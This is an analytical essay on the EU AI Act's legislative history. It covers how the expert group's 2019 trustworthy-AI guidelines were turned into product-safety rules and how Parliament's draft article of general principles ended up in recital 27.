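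The charge of industry capture fits the other well-known deletion less well. The December draft had a subsection on long-term risks, including artificial consciousness and AI that improves itself without supervision. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, both academics, threatened to leave the group if the subsection stayed. Smuha recalls that members debated the point until the last hour of the last meeting, and that they often did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. The final text keeps a short paragraph on longer-term concerns and moves the contested examples to a footnote, noting that many members found them unrealistic. Outside the group, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, sided with Metzinger, whom he had helped with some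 passages that the group did not use.

The idea of a prohibition came back within three months. In its June 2019 policy recommendations, which Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting, the group called for a precautionary approach to AI applications with "unacceptable" risks and asked the Commission to explore binding rules for the critical concerns. As Smuha points out in the 2025 chapter, the Commission ignored the suggestion about unacceptable harm in its February 2020 White Paper. A list of banned practices appeared only in the 2021 proposal.

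### From principles to a checklist

The December draft had five principles, taken from the academic project AI4People, which had borrowed four of them from medical ethics. The group dropped beneficence ("do good"), which was among the most disputed points. It also reorganised the requirements into a final seven. The table shows the principle that each one mainly serves and the December requirements that went into it.

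| Final requirement | Main principle | Requirements in the December draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human autonomy | Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Explicability | Transparency |
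| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness; prevention of harm | None |
| Accountability | Fairness | Accountability |

The expert group merged four pairs of requirements, reducing the total from ten to six, and added one on sustainability. The new requirement seems to take over part of the principle of beneficence, since the draft had discussed sustainability mainly under that principle. The draft also mentioned the environment under "do no harm", but did not make it a requirement.

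The third chapter of the guidelines turns the requirements into questions that a developer or deployer can ask about a particular system. One example is human oversight, which derives from the principle of respect for human autonomy. In the December draft, the corresponding requirement was still mostly that systems with more autonomy need more testing and stricter governance. The draft adds that someone working with an AI system should be free to depart from its recommendation.

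In the final version, the group described three forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene in the system's design and monitors it while it runs. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects, and can decide not to use it. The guidelines don't prescribe any one form, and they say that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

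The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the group published in July 2020, includes a question about which of the arrangements applies. It also covers whether the people in charge have been trained in oversight, whether there is a way to detect and respond to harmful effects, and whether a stop button or similar procedure can safely abort an operation. A company can answer "no" to the last three questions and still sell the system, but the questions are more specific than the principle, and an engineer can act on them.

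The group wanted to test the list on real uses before publishing the guidelines but ran out of time, so it persuaded the Commission to run a pilot instead. According to the European Commission, organisations tested the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and reported their experience through a survey, interviews and an online forum. Smuha had hoped the results would inform policy. They may have, but the Commission published its White Paper five months before the revised list was ready, so it had settled on new duties for high-risk AI before the group finished drawing lessons from the pilot.

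### Legality as a premise, tensions without a ranking

The first component of trustworthy AI in the December draft combined respect for fundamental rights, existing regulation and ethical principles. Several commenters objected to this mix of law and ethics, and some suspected that it would let companies present legal duties as voluntary commitments. The group asked a small legal task force to review the text, which led to the separate component of "lawful" AI.

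The guidelines assume that everyone complies with existing law and give advice only on ethical and robust AI. This answered the objection, but it also meant that they contain no analysis of where existing law fell short. A reader can learn that a decision should be explainable, but not whether someone refused a loan already had a right to an explanation or needed a new right. The Commission's White Paper took up the question of legal gaps. Recital 27 of the Act preserves the separation by keeping the seven principles apart from the binding requirements.

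The group left legislators more work to do on conflicts between values. The December draft gives examples: publishing how a system works can help people misuse it, and finding bias may require data that privacy rules protect. It offers "no set way to deal with such trade-offs". Commenters asked for more guidance, and the group added a section on this. Under the final text, developers should identify the conflict, then justify and document their choice. The group listed the December requirements alphabetically to stress that they were equally important, and it did not rank the final seven either.

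The guidelines' advice to document the reasons for a trade-off is defensible in a voluntary text, because the right balance depends on the use. A legislator has less room to leave the question open. Predictive policing, one of the guidelines' examples, may reduce crime but involves surveillance that restricts liberty. Documenting the reasons does not settle whether the police may use it, so the negotiators of the Act had to decide such questions. For the conflict between reducing bias and protecting privacy, they wrote a specific rule that lets providers process sensitive personal data to detect bias under strict conditions.

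### Delay or preparation

"Ethics washing" means using voluntary ethical commitments to put off binding law. In Metzinger, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed from the week the guidelines came out, the charge is in the title. Companies, he told European university leaders in a speech reported by Times Higher Education, "organise and cultivate ethical debates" in order to delay or avoid regulation. He did not think the guidelines worthless. Extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* show him calling them a compromise he was "not proud" of and also the best document in the world on the subject. He even objected to the title, since in his view only people can be trustworthy and machines cannot. (The final guidelines have a partial answer: the word applies to the people and processes around a system as well as to the system.)

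There is some evidence of delay. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear of missing the deadline for the guidelines, and had not resumed it when they were published in April 2019. This gave Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, at least five months without that discussion. The group's mandate is better evidence than its timetable. In 2019 Smuha replied to the critics that the group had only done what the Commission asked, that many EU laws already applied to AI, and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. In the 2025 chapter, Smuha is less protective of the Commission, writing that it chose voluntary guidelines in line with industry's warnings that regulation would set Europe further back.

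Any attempt to stall legislation does not seem to have succeeded. In June 2019 the group recommended making the guidelines mandatory for AI in the public sector. It also asked the Commission to consider requiring companies to assess their AI systems, including the effects on fundamental rights, and to make the systems traceable and open to audit. Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy, called the recommendations "an essential input", as AIhub (2019) reported. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days.

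Smuha says "we will never know" whether the recommendations caused that promise. They came first, but the promise could equally have come from public anger at technology companies after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy allegedly used personal data to manipulate voters. The group's influence on the law's content is easier to establish. The European Commission describes the White Paper as "largely inspired" by the group's work, and the duties the paper proposed for high-risk systems follow the seven requirements.

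Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022), in *Of Hypothesis and Facts*, indirectly support the view that the groundwork mattered. They compared the proposal with the answers of 1,216 respondents to the Commission's public consultation on the White Paper. Fewer than 3 percent thought existing law was adequate, and more than 37 percent wanted a new framework. But only 37.66 percent agreed with confining new duties to high-risk systems, while 27.22 percent disagreed, and the written answers leaned towards separate rules for each sector. The Commission proposed one law for all sectors, with its main duties confined to high-risk systems. Grozdanovski and De Cooman conclude that it was following a policy strategy it already had. The expert group shared that strategy, so their finding does not show that the guidelines determined the Commission's choice.

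Metzinger's complaints changed after the White Paper. In April 2020, he and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, objected in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger still called the basic European idea exactly right. Ethics washing is a plausible account of what some companies hoped to gain from the guidelines, but a weak account of the guidelines' effect, because the Commission used them as a source for binding duties within a year. The Commission used them selectively, though, since the group had written the seven requirements for all AI systems and the White Paper applied its new duties only to high-risk ones.

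## How the proposal turned principles into product rules

The European Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The accompanying *Explanatory Memorandum* describes the requirements for high-risk systems as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines" of the expert group. That is a fair description of the technical content, but the Commission recast the group's material in the form of existing product-safety laws, such as those on toys and medical devices. That form suits some of the seven requirements well and has no obvious place for others, and it probably did more than any later amendment to determine which ones were kept.

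### The treaty article

The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power, so every proposal names a treaty article as its legal basis. The Commission chose Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. No treaty article gives the EU a general power to legislate on ethics or fundamental rights, so the Commission had to identify a problem in the market. It pointed to member states that were considering their own AI rules. Differing national rules would split the market and leave companies unsure what applied to them.

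Recital 1 of the proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, states that the regulation's purpose is to improve the functioning of the internal market. It lists health, safety and fundamental rights as "overriding reasons of public interest" that the regulation also pursues, and adds that the regulation prevents member states from imposing their own restrictions. This makes any omission more serious, because national parliaments have less room to fill the gap.

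Article 16 of the same treaty, on data protection, is the proposal's second legal basis, but only for the limits on police use of biometric identification. A draft that the French legal blog hervecausse.info obtained before publication, *Regulation on a European Approach for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), cites only Article 114, so the drafters may have added Article 16 late.

Article 114 has limits as a legal basis. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive against tobacco advertising, partly because a ban on posters and branded ashtrays did nothing to help trade between countries. Smuha doubts that the two legal bases are enough for rules on AI in the public sector, and thinks a court could annul parts of the Act. She also argues that Article 114's focus on the single market narrows the aims the Act can pursue.

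Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explains the Act's stated purpose but few of the proposal's specific omissions. Its third paragraph requires the Commission to aim for a high level of environmental and consumer protection in its proposals, so the drafters did not have to leave the environment to voluntary codes. The adopted Act has the same two legal bases as the proposal, yet it gives people a right to complain to an authority (Article 85) and a right to an explanation of some decisions (Article 86), neither of which was in the proposal. Since the treaty allowed both rights, the proposal most likely omitted them because it followed the product-safety model.

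### How product-safety law works

Most EU product legislation follows a pattern from the 1980s that the EU revised in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework. Legislators write short "essential requirements", and standards organisations work out the technical detail. The manufacturer then carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the requirements, either alone or with an independent testing body called a notified body. If the product passes, the manufacturer signs a declaration and puts the letters CE on the product. National authorities inspect products already on the market and can order a manufacturer to withdraw them.

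The proposal classed software for ranking job applicants as high-risk. A company selling it would have to manage the risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test for accuracy. It would then assess its own compliance, sign the declaration, affix the CE marking and enter the system in an EU database. An employer that bought the software would have to follow the instructions, monitor how it worked and keep the logs. The proposal gave rejected applicants no rights to invoke and did not require the employer to tell them that software had ranked them, although data protection law might.

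The proposal's risk tiers fit the group's view that the right safeguards depend on context. A system's tier depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines. The Commission listed as high-risk only uses whose risks had already appeared or were likely to appear soon, and it could later add uses only within the areas already listed. Tiers cannot be used to set a duty that everyone owes, although the guidelines addressed everyone. They also miss harm that builds up across many systems that are each harmless enough alone, such as the combined effect of thousands of recommendation programs on what people read.

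Conformity assessment works for anything that a provider can settle before a sale and an assessor can verify from a file, such as test results, data records or a stop button. It can't show whether recruiters ever overrule a system's ranking of applicants, because that depends on the employer. The procedure also assumes that the product stays the same. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI*, describes an emergency department whose triage system the provider retrains every night during a disease outbreak, while hospital engineers also make changes. The provider insists that it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Under the Act, a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment, so someone has to decide when a series of small updates has become substantial.

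The proposal also let providers assess themselves for nearly all the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, so these assessments would not be independent. Only systems for identifying people remotely by their biometric data could need assessment by a notified body, and a provider could avoid this by following harmonised standards. The Commission reasoned that few people yet knew how to audit AI. In its consultation, more than half of the respondents who gave an opinion on enforcement, especially business associations, preferred self-assessment for high-risk systems with official checks afterwards.

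The CE marking shows buyers that the manufacturer declares the product compliant. A product either has the mark or doesn't, so the mark cannot show the trade-offs that the guidelines ask developers to justify and document, such as making a system accurate but hard to explain, or accepting some loss of privacy to reduce bias. The people whom a system ranks or scores will usually never see the mark.

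### The seven requirements, article by article

The table matches the guidelines' requirements to provisions in the proposal. The numbers are those of the adopted Act, with the proposal's in brackets where they differ. Some matches are a matter of judgement, especially under well-being and accountability.

| Requirement | Binding articles in the proposal | Voluntary codes for all systems, Article 95 (69) | No counterpart |
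|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, human oversight; 5, bans on some manipulation | | Assessment of effects on rights before use |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, risk management; 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | 10, data quality | | Privacy and access to data, left to data protection law |
| Transparency | 11, documentation; 12, logs; 13, information for deployers; 50 (52), notices for chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes | | Explanation to the person affected |
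| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, examination of data for bias | Accessibility; participation of stakeholders; diverse development teams | A general duty to avoid unfair outcomes |
| Societal and environmental well-being | At most 5, the ban on social scoring by public authorities | Environmental sustainability | Effects on society and democracy |
| Accountability | 17, quality management; 43, conformity assessment; 72 (61), monitoring after sale; 73 (62), reporting of serious incidents | | Redress; outside audit in most cases |

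Articles 9 to 15 applied only to high-risk systems. For all others, the Commission and the member states were to encourage codes of conduct in which companies voluntarily adopted the same requirements. The values in the third column were voluntary even for high-risk systems. A provider of triage software would have broken no rule in the proposal by ignoring the software's energy use or making its screens unusable for a blind nurse. In the adopted version of the article on codes of conduct, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, the codes may include "applicable elements" of the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI, the same guidelines that supplied the content of the binding requirements.

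Redress is the clearest case of a requirement with no counterpart in the proposal. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 had still called for effective judicial redress for people harmed by AI. In the proposal's memorandum, the Commission argued that transparency, traceability and strong checks after sale would make redress possible under existing law. But the proposal sent most of this information to deployers, as instructions, and to authorities, as a technical file available on request. An applicant who suspected discrimination would have had to persuade an authority or a court to obtain it. The Commission dealt with compensation in a separate proposal, an AI liability directive, which it published in 2022 and withdrew in 2025.

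### From the White Paper to Option 3+

The Commission largely decided in its White Paper which principles would become legal duties. It noted that existing law already reflected some of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability and human oversight. Its list of possible duties for high-risk systems covered training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, along with special rules for remote biometric identification. Articles 10 to 15 follow this list closely. The list left out environmental well-being, accessibility and participation. The White Paper also suggested a prior conformity assessment modelled on product law, more than a year before the proposal.

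The European Commission ran a public consultation from 19 February to 14 June 2020 and received 1,215 contributions, including 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, and 152 from academic and research institutions. The Commission reported that most respondents explicitly favoured a risk-based approach. In Grozdanovski and De Cooman's analysis, only about 38 percent agreed with confining new duties to high-risk systems. These findings are compatible, because someone can want stricter rules for riskier systems and still want some rules for the rest.

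The Commission then compared five options in an impact assessment, the study of costs and benefits that accompanies major proposals:

- Option 1 was a voluntary labelling scheme.
- Option 2 was separate legislation for each sector or problem.
- Option 3 was one law for all sectors, with binding requirements for high-risk systems.
- Option 3+ added voluntary codes of conduct for other systems.
- Option 4 was one law with binding requirements for every AI system.

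The options differ in whom the requirements would bind and how firmly, but the requirements cover the same values in each. An assessment of these options could show that Option 4 would cost too much, but not what a duty on accessibility or energy use would cost or achieve.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which vets the Commission's impact assessments, gave a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. The Commission rewrote much of the assessment and received a positive opinion on 21 March 2021, a month before it published the proposal. The Commission chose Option 3+. It estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4 percent, to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Deployers would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent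 of AI systems to be high-risk, so Option 4, which covered all AI systems, would have imposed these costs on at least six times as many. That comparison assumes a general duty would have to be as heavy as the high-risk requirements, but a short rule for all systems could have cost far less.

### Why the Commission chose this form

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the Commission, explained the approach in IESE Insight's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an interview from the summer of 2024. The aim was common rules that let AI products circulate freely and gave people grounds to trust them. The drafters kept the requirements "fairly high level" and left the technical detail to standards, so that engineers could go on finding new solutions. Mazzini also said that a legal framework "by its nature requires a black-and-white approach". He was talking about which technologies the law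 covers, but the point also applies to duties, since a company either has one or doesn't. The interview is good evidence of how the drafters justified the design, but weaker evidence of what they rejected and why, because Mazzini gave it three years later and nobody asked him about the missing principles.

In October 2020, Parliament adopted a resolution that included the full text of a regulation on ethical principles for AI. The Commission wrote that it had taken the resolution into account "in full respect of proportionality, subsidiarity and better law making principles", but it then proposed a different kind of law. It therefore knew of a model that began from principles and chose not to use it.

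In *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform in the European Union*, Justo-Hanani (2022) used process tracing to test three explanations for the reform: global economic competition, the EU's institutional structure, and the preferences of domestic actors. Justo-Hanani concludes that all three mattered and that they help explain different stages, from defining the problem to making the decision. Together they account well for a cautious, market-minded reform. They are less useful for identifying why the EU chose a product-safety law, because all three predict one. Competition with the United States and China favours light obligations, the EU's strongest legislative power is over the market, and companies were already used to CE marking.

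Regine Paul, a political scientist in Norway, drew on policy documents and interviews with experts from the Commission and the expert group, according to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act*. Paul concludes that sorting AI by risk helped the Commission create the market it wanted, one with a European brand of trusted AI. On this reading, the risk tiers were partly meant to tell investors that most AI would remain free of new rules.

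### The critics and the reply

The first detailed criticism of the proposal came within months. *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, 2021) took up "lawful" AI, the component that the expert group had left undeveloped, and argued that it should rest on fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy. Its central objection is that the proposal treats threats to rights like product safety risks, which a manufacturer can reduce to a tolerable level, as a toymaker does with the risk of choking. A right belongs to each person, and anyone who interferes with it has to show that the interference is necessary and proportionate. If hiring software discriminates against one applicant in a thousand, the low rate does not justify the discrimination against that applicant. The paper also criticised the proposal for weak enforcement and too few opportunities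 for public participation.

In the later chapter, Smuha argues that most of the high-risk requirements are meant to ensure that a system performs consistently and as its provider claims. That helps to protect rights, but a system can perform as claimed and still treat people badly. The provider also judges which remaining risks are acceptable, although other people bear them.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) criticise the proposal's use of the word "trustworthy", which they argue came to mean AI whose risks are acceptable. Drawing on a review of research on trust in public-sector AI, they call this idea of trust simplistic and doubt that the law can produce the public confidence it promises. People might trust a system more or less than it deserves. Their evidence concerns the public sector, so it applies better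 to AI in a welfare office than to an AI component in a lift.

Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, objects that the Act has no guiding principles at its core, unlike the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which opens with principles such as collecting no more data than a purpose requires. The GDPR makes each organisation assess the risk of its own data processing, whereas the AI Act uses a closed list, which can miss new dangers and catch harmless uses, such as software that automates part of an exam. Mantelero sees this outcome as part of a pattern in the regulation of young technologies. Legislators tolerated the side effects of steam power and the early internet in return for the expected benefits, and tightened the rules later. The EU had another reason to be lenient, because its own AI companies were weak.

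The usual reply is that an authority can enforce a testable duty but not a general principle. Mantelero provides some of the best evidence for this, though he wanted principles. Parliament tried to restore them in 2023 with an article based on the guidelines, and Mantelero judged that most of the article either repeated existing law or was too vague to guide a developer. Its promise that AI would benefit all human beings could not be kept, because some legitimate uses of AI leave particular people worse off.

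Data protection law is only limited evidence that regulators could have enforced AI principles directly. Data protection authorities do enforce principles, and can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaching them. But those principles are specific to one field and, as Mantelero notes, have more than four decades of law and practice behind them, which AI principles lacked in 2021. The high-risk duties the Commission proposed were also hard to test, because they required "appropriate" measures and left the tests to standards that nobody had written yet.

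Some of the principles the proposal omitted were specific enough to test. Accessibility was testable in 2021 because the EU already had two directives on it, but the proposal left it to voluntary codes. Article 16 of the adopted Act requires providers of high-risk systems to comply with both directives. The proposal also omitted a right to complain, which is as easy to verify as a duty to keep logs. Vagueness is most convincing as an explanation for the omission of societal well-being, where it is hard to say what a company would have to do.

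## The article of general principles and its move to the preamble

The Commission's proposal had no article of general principles, so Parliament added one in its June 2023 mandate. Draft Article 4a, "General principles applicable to all AI systems", applied equally to spam filters and to software that ranks job applicants. The adopted Act has no such article. Recital 27 repeats the draft article's definitions of the principles almost word for word but does not make them a duty.

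### A late article with a soft duty

Parliament had wanted something like Article 4a since its resolution of October 2020, but the article arrived late. According to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the office of the two rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, circulated it shortly before a meeting in the last week of April 2023. The political groups reached their deal on the whole Act on 27 April. The rapporteurs wanted the article's principles to go into technical standards and guidance, and did not intend the article to create obligations. Accountability is already missing from the six principles Euractiv lists.

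Under paragraph 1, all operators "shall make their best efforts" to follow the principles when they build or use an AI system or a foundation model. "Operators" is the Act's term for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain. Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many uses. This is a duty to try, so a company that tried and failed to follow the principles would not have broken it.

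Paragraph 2 removed most of the remaining force of paragraph 1. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would comply with the principles by meeting the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the related duties, and providers of foundation models would comply by meeting the articles on those models. For all other systems, companies could apply the principles through transparency notices, standards or voluntary codes, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". Paragraph 1 therefore required the maker of a spam filter, for example, to do its best to respect the principles, while paragraph 2 said this created no new obligation. A court would have had to reconcile the two paragraphs, and it is hard to see how an authority could have fined anyone under paragraph 1 alone.

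Paragraph 3 was stronger, because it bound public bodies. It required the Commission and the AI Office, a new EU body that Parliament wanted to create, to write the principles into their requests to the standards organisations. Those organisations had to treat the principles as "outcome-based objectives" when they wrote standards for high-risk AI. An outcome-based objective describes a result, such as recruiters being able to overrule a ranking, whereas a procedural one might only require a manual on how to do it. Harmonised standards carry a presumption of compliance, so most providers would have had to take account of any principle included in one.

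### Seven principles and six definitions

The table compares the Commission's summary of the guidelines with Article 4a and with the recital.

| Principle | Guidelines, 2019 | Draft Article 4a, 2023 | Change in recital 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Informed decisions; oversight by humans | A tool that serves people, respects dignity and autonomy, and stays under appropriate human control | None |
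| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack; fallback plan; accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | Minimal unintended and unexpected harm; robustness; resilience against malicious third parties | "Unexpected" and "malicious" go |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, data quality, rules on access | Compliance with existing privacy rules; data of high quality and integrity | None |
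| Transparency | Traceability; explanation to the person concerned; notice that it is AI | "Appropriate" traceability and explainability; notice; information on limits and on people's rights | "Users" become "deployers" |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias; accessibility regardless of disability; participation | Diverse actors; equal access, gender equality, cultural diversity; no unlawful bias | None |
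| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to all, including future generations; care for the environment and other living beings | Sustainable and environmentally friendly; benefit to all human beings; monitoring of long-term effects | None |
| Accountability | Audit and redress | Absent | Named, but not defined |

Most of the guidelines' content that recital 27 omits was already missing from Parliament's article. Some of it is in binding articles instead, such as accuracy in Article 15. But Parliament dropped the references to future generations and other living beings before the trilogues began.

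Parliament narrowed the fairness principle. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid unfair bias. Article 4a would have required them to avoid only discriminatory impacts and unfair biases "that are prohibited by Union or national law", which they already had to avoid. Software that charges people in poor neighbourhoods more, for example, may be unfair but legal, in which case Parliament's definition would not have covered it.

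Recital 27 keeps this limit but attributes it to the expert group's guidelines, introducing the definitions with "According to the Guidelines" although the wording is Parliament's. The expert group called its sixth requirement "societal and environmental well-being", while Article 4a has "social". The recital uses "societal" in its list of seven principles and "social" in the definition a few lines later, so the drafters evidently took the list from the guidelines and the definitions from Article 4a. Anyone who knows the guidelines only through the Act is likely to think the expert group merely asked companies to obey discrimination law.

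This mix of sources also explains why the recital names accountability but doesn't define it. The recital lists seven principles because the guidelines have seven, but it defines only the six that were in Article 4a. Parliament may have thought accountability unnecessary in Article 4a because its mandate dealt with complaints and explanations in separate articles, but that is a guess.

The wording of the well-being principle barely changed when it moved from Article 4a to the recital. Of the 38 words after "means that" in Article 4a's definition, the recital replaces only "shall be" with "are", an edit distance of 3 (two words deleted and one inserted). The same edit appears in all six definitions and turns each one from an instruction into a description.

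### When the article disappeared

Article 4a was still in the four-column document two weeks before the last trilogue, in rows 177b to 177k of the Council of the European Union's table of 24 November 2023. All the rows are red. Parliament's column contains the text, and the columns for the Commission, the Council and the draft agreement are empty. The negotiators had provisionally agreed dozens of articles at the second and third trilogues, including the one on standards, but not Article 4a. It is also missing from the list of articles ready for agreement in the Council's September note.

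The text of Article 4a appears a second time in the column for the Presidency's compromise proposals, but this doesn't establish that Spain had decided to accept it. Copied text loses the strikethrough that marks deletions, so a proposal to delete the article can look identical to a proposal to keep it. The rest of the column is also inconclusive. Parliament's definition of a "widespread infringement" appears there in the same way and is in the adopted Act, but a Presidency that accepted Parliament's wording in full would have had little left to negotiate in these rows. The table proves little more than that the article was still open on 24 November.

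The article of general principles was gone by 21 January 2024. In Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), an Austrian law firm's copy of the text of that date, the article on AI literacy (draft Article 4b) directly follows the definitions in Article 3, and the principles are in recital 27 (draft recital 14a). According to a note of 26 January from the Presidency of the Council of the European Union, staff spent January aligning the recitals with the articles "as agreed during the final trilogue". If that is accurate, negotiators had removed the article by the end of that trilogue on 8 December 2023, and staff may have finished the recital afterwards.

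The move weakened paragraph 3 the most. That paragraph placed a duty on the Commission and the standards organisations, but the recital only encourages all stakeholders, including standards organisations, to "take into account as appropriate" the principles when they develop "voluntary best practices and standards". Paragraph 1 lost less because it had little force to begin with. The recital replaces it with a call to apply the principles "when possible" in the design and use of AI models. The word "models" looks like a drafting error, since all six definitions are about systems.

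### Why it moved

The simplest explanation is that the member states didn't want the article. In a 2022 note on its redraft, the Council of the European Union, which represents them, had already explained that codes of conduct should encourage companies to apply the high-risk requirements voluntarily to other systems. An article that addressed every operator, even gently, did not fit that approach.

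The Presidency's questions to the ambassadors are better evidence. When it wanted to concede something to Parliament, it sought their permission first. In the November note it told them that some form of rights assessment was "absolutely necessary" for a deal, and asked whether they could accept a light version. None of the six questions in that note concerns general principles, and neither do the three in the follow-up note of 28 November. A Presidency that planned to accept a new article binding every operator would almost certainly have asked. The omission makes it unlikely that Spain meant to accept the article as it stood, but it does not show that any government objected. The governments may never have discussed it.

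Duplication is a weaker explanation. Under paragraph 2 of Article 4a, the principles added nothing for high-risk systems, and negotiators could have cited Mantelero's criticism that the article mostly repeated existing law. But other systems had no duties for the principles to duplicate. Parliament's version of Article 40 also told those who write standards to take the principles into account, but it relied on Article 4a to define them. The negotiators also kept at least one soft duty for all systems in the articles, the literacy duty.

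Negotiators quickly accepted a specific version of a principle, Parliament's proposal that providers of high-risk systems ensure their products meet accessibility requirements. The Council of the European Union's table of 10 July 2023 shows that row in green after only two technical meetings, with references to two existing directives added. Article 4a, which promised "equal access" in general terms, was still red in November.

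Parliament might also have traded the article for something else. In the January note, the Presidency told the governments what the Council had conceded in return for some of its gains. To keep the exceptions for the police, the Council had to accept Parliament's demands on who supervises them, and it had to restore the Commission's control over emergency exemptions to avoid judicial authorisation of them. Article 4a does not appear in either exchange or elsewhere in the note's fourteen points, and it was not one of the twelve topics for the final trilogue. This is evidence against a trade but does not rule one out, because the note gives only the Council's side and a trade over something so minor could have gone unrecorded.

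The drafts show that the article was removed between 24 November and 21 January, and that Parliament's definitions became the recital. They don't show who proposed the move. Most likely the Council never took up the article, and Parliament's negotiators accepted a recital because they had designed the article to create no obligations and so had little to lose. If so, they gave up paragraph 3 for little in return.

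### Environmental well-being

The high-risk articles cover at least part of the same ground as most of the seven requirements, so the loss of Article 4a changed little for them. Environmental well-being had almost no such cover. The Commission's proposal left it to voluntary codes, except that providers of high-risk systems had to report serious incidents, which included serious damage to the environment. The proposal counted incidents that led to such damage, might have led to it or might still lead to it. The Council narrowed this to incidents that actually lead to damage, and the negotiators adopted its wording. The rule would cover a faulty control system that releases chemicals into a river, but not the electricity that a system uses while working properly.

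Parliament also tried to regulate AI's ordinary energy consumption. Its mandate, which the law firm Bird & Bird reproduced in a clean copy titled *Reading version of the current draft of the AI Act* (2023), required high-risk systems to be able to record their energy use and environmental impact over their whole life. Providers of foundation models would have had to design them using standards for reducing energy use and waste, once those standards existed. Euractiv reported that the Greens also secured a provision classifying AI that manages critical infrastructure, such as energy grids, as high-risk if it posed a severe environmental risk.

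None of these provisions survived in that form. Negotiators provisionally agreed Article 12, the logging article, by early October 2023, and the adopted version does not require energy records, so Parliament had probably given up that requirement before the December negotiations. The infrastructure provision was also dropped. In the January draft, the test for whether a listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules refers only to health, safety and fundamental rights.

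Energy requirements returned in the rules for general-purpose models, the negotiators' new name for foundation models. On 28 November, in a note from the Council of the European Union, the Presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept "some limited additions" to future codes of practice, covering the measurement of energy consumption. These would apply only to models with systemic risks, meaning the most powerful ones. The final text went further in one respect, because Annex XI of the adopted Act, as published by the Council of the EU, requires the technical documentation of a general-purpose model to include its known or estimated energy consumption. Providers that don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources they used. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

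Only Parliament's mandate had energy rules for such models, and the Presidency treated the subject as a concession that needed approval, so the annex entry very probably came from Parliament. But the entry only requires providers to keep an energy figure on file and show it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. They don't have to publish the figure or reduce it.

Articles 40 and 95 of the adopted Act also deal with energy use or the environment:

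- Article 40 obliges the Commission to ask the standards organisations for documents on reporting and documentation that would help cut the energy and other resources high-risk systems use, and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models.
- Article 95 (draft Article 69) has the AI Office and the member states facilitate voluntary codes of conduct, which may cover the environmental impact of any AI system.

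Article 40 binds the Commission and Article 95 binds the public bodies that promote the codes, so neither obliges companies to do anything. Recital 165, which supports Article 95, encourages providers and deployers of all systems, high-risk or not, to make further voluntary commitments on the ethics guidelines and environmental sustainability. The 2026 amendment left the scheme voluntary. In its current form, Article 95 also requires the AI Office and the member states to consider the interests of small mid-caps, companies just above the usual size limit for small businesses, when they encourage codes.

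### What a recital can still do

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot itself be one, and added in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can use a preamble to depart from the articles. Recitals can still matter a great deal in interpreting the articles. An article of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. On 7 December 2023, while the last trilogue on the AI Act was under way, the court held that a credit agency's score counts as a "decision" under that article when a lender relies heavily on it. It read the word broadly, partly because a recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

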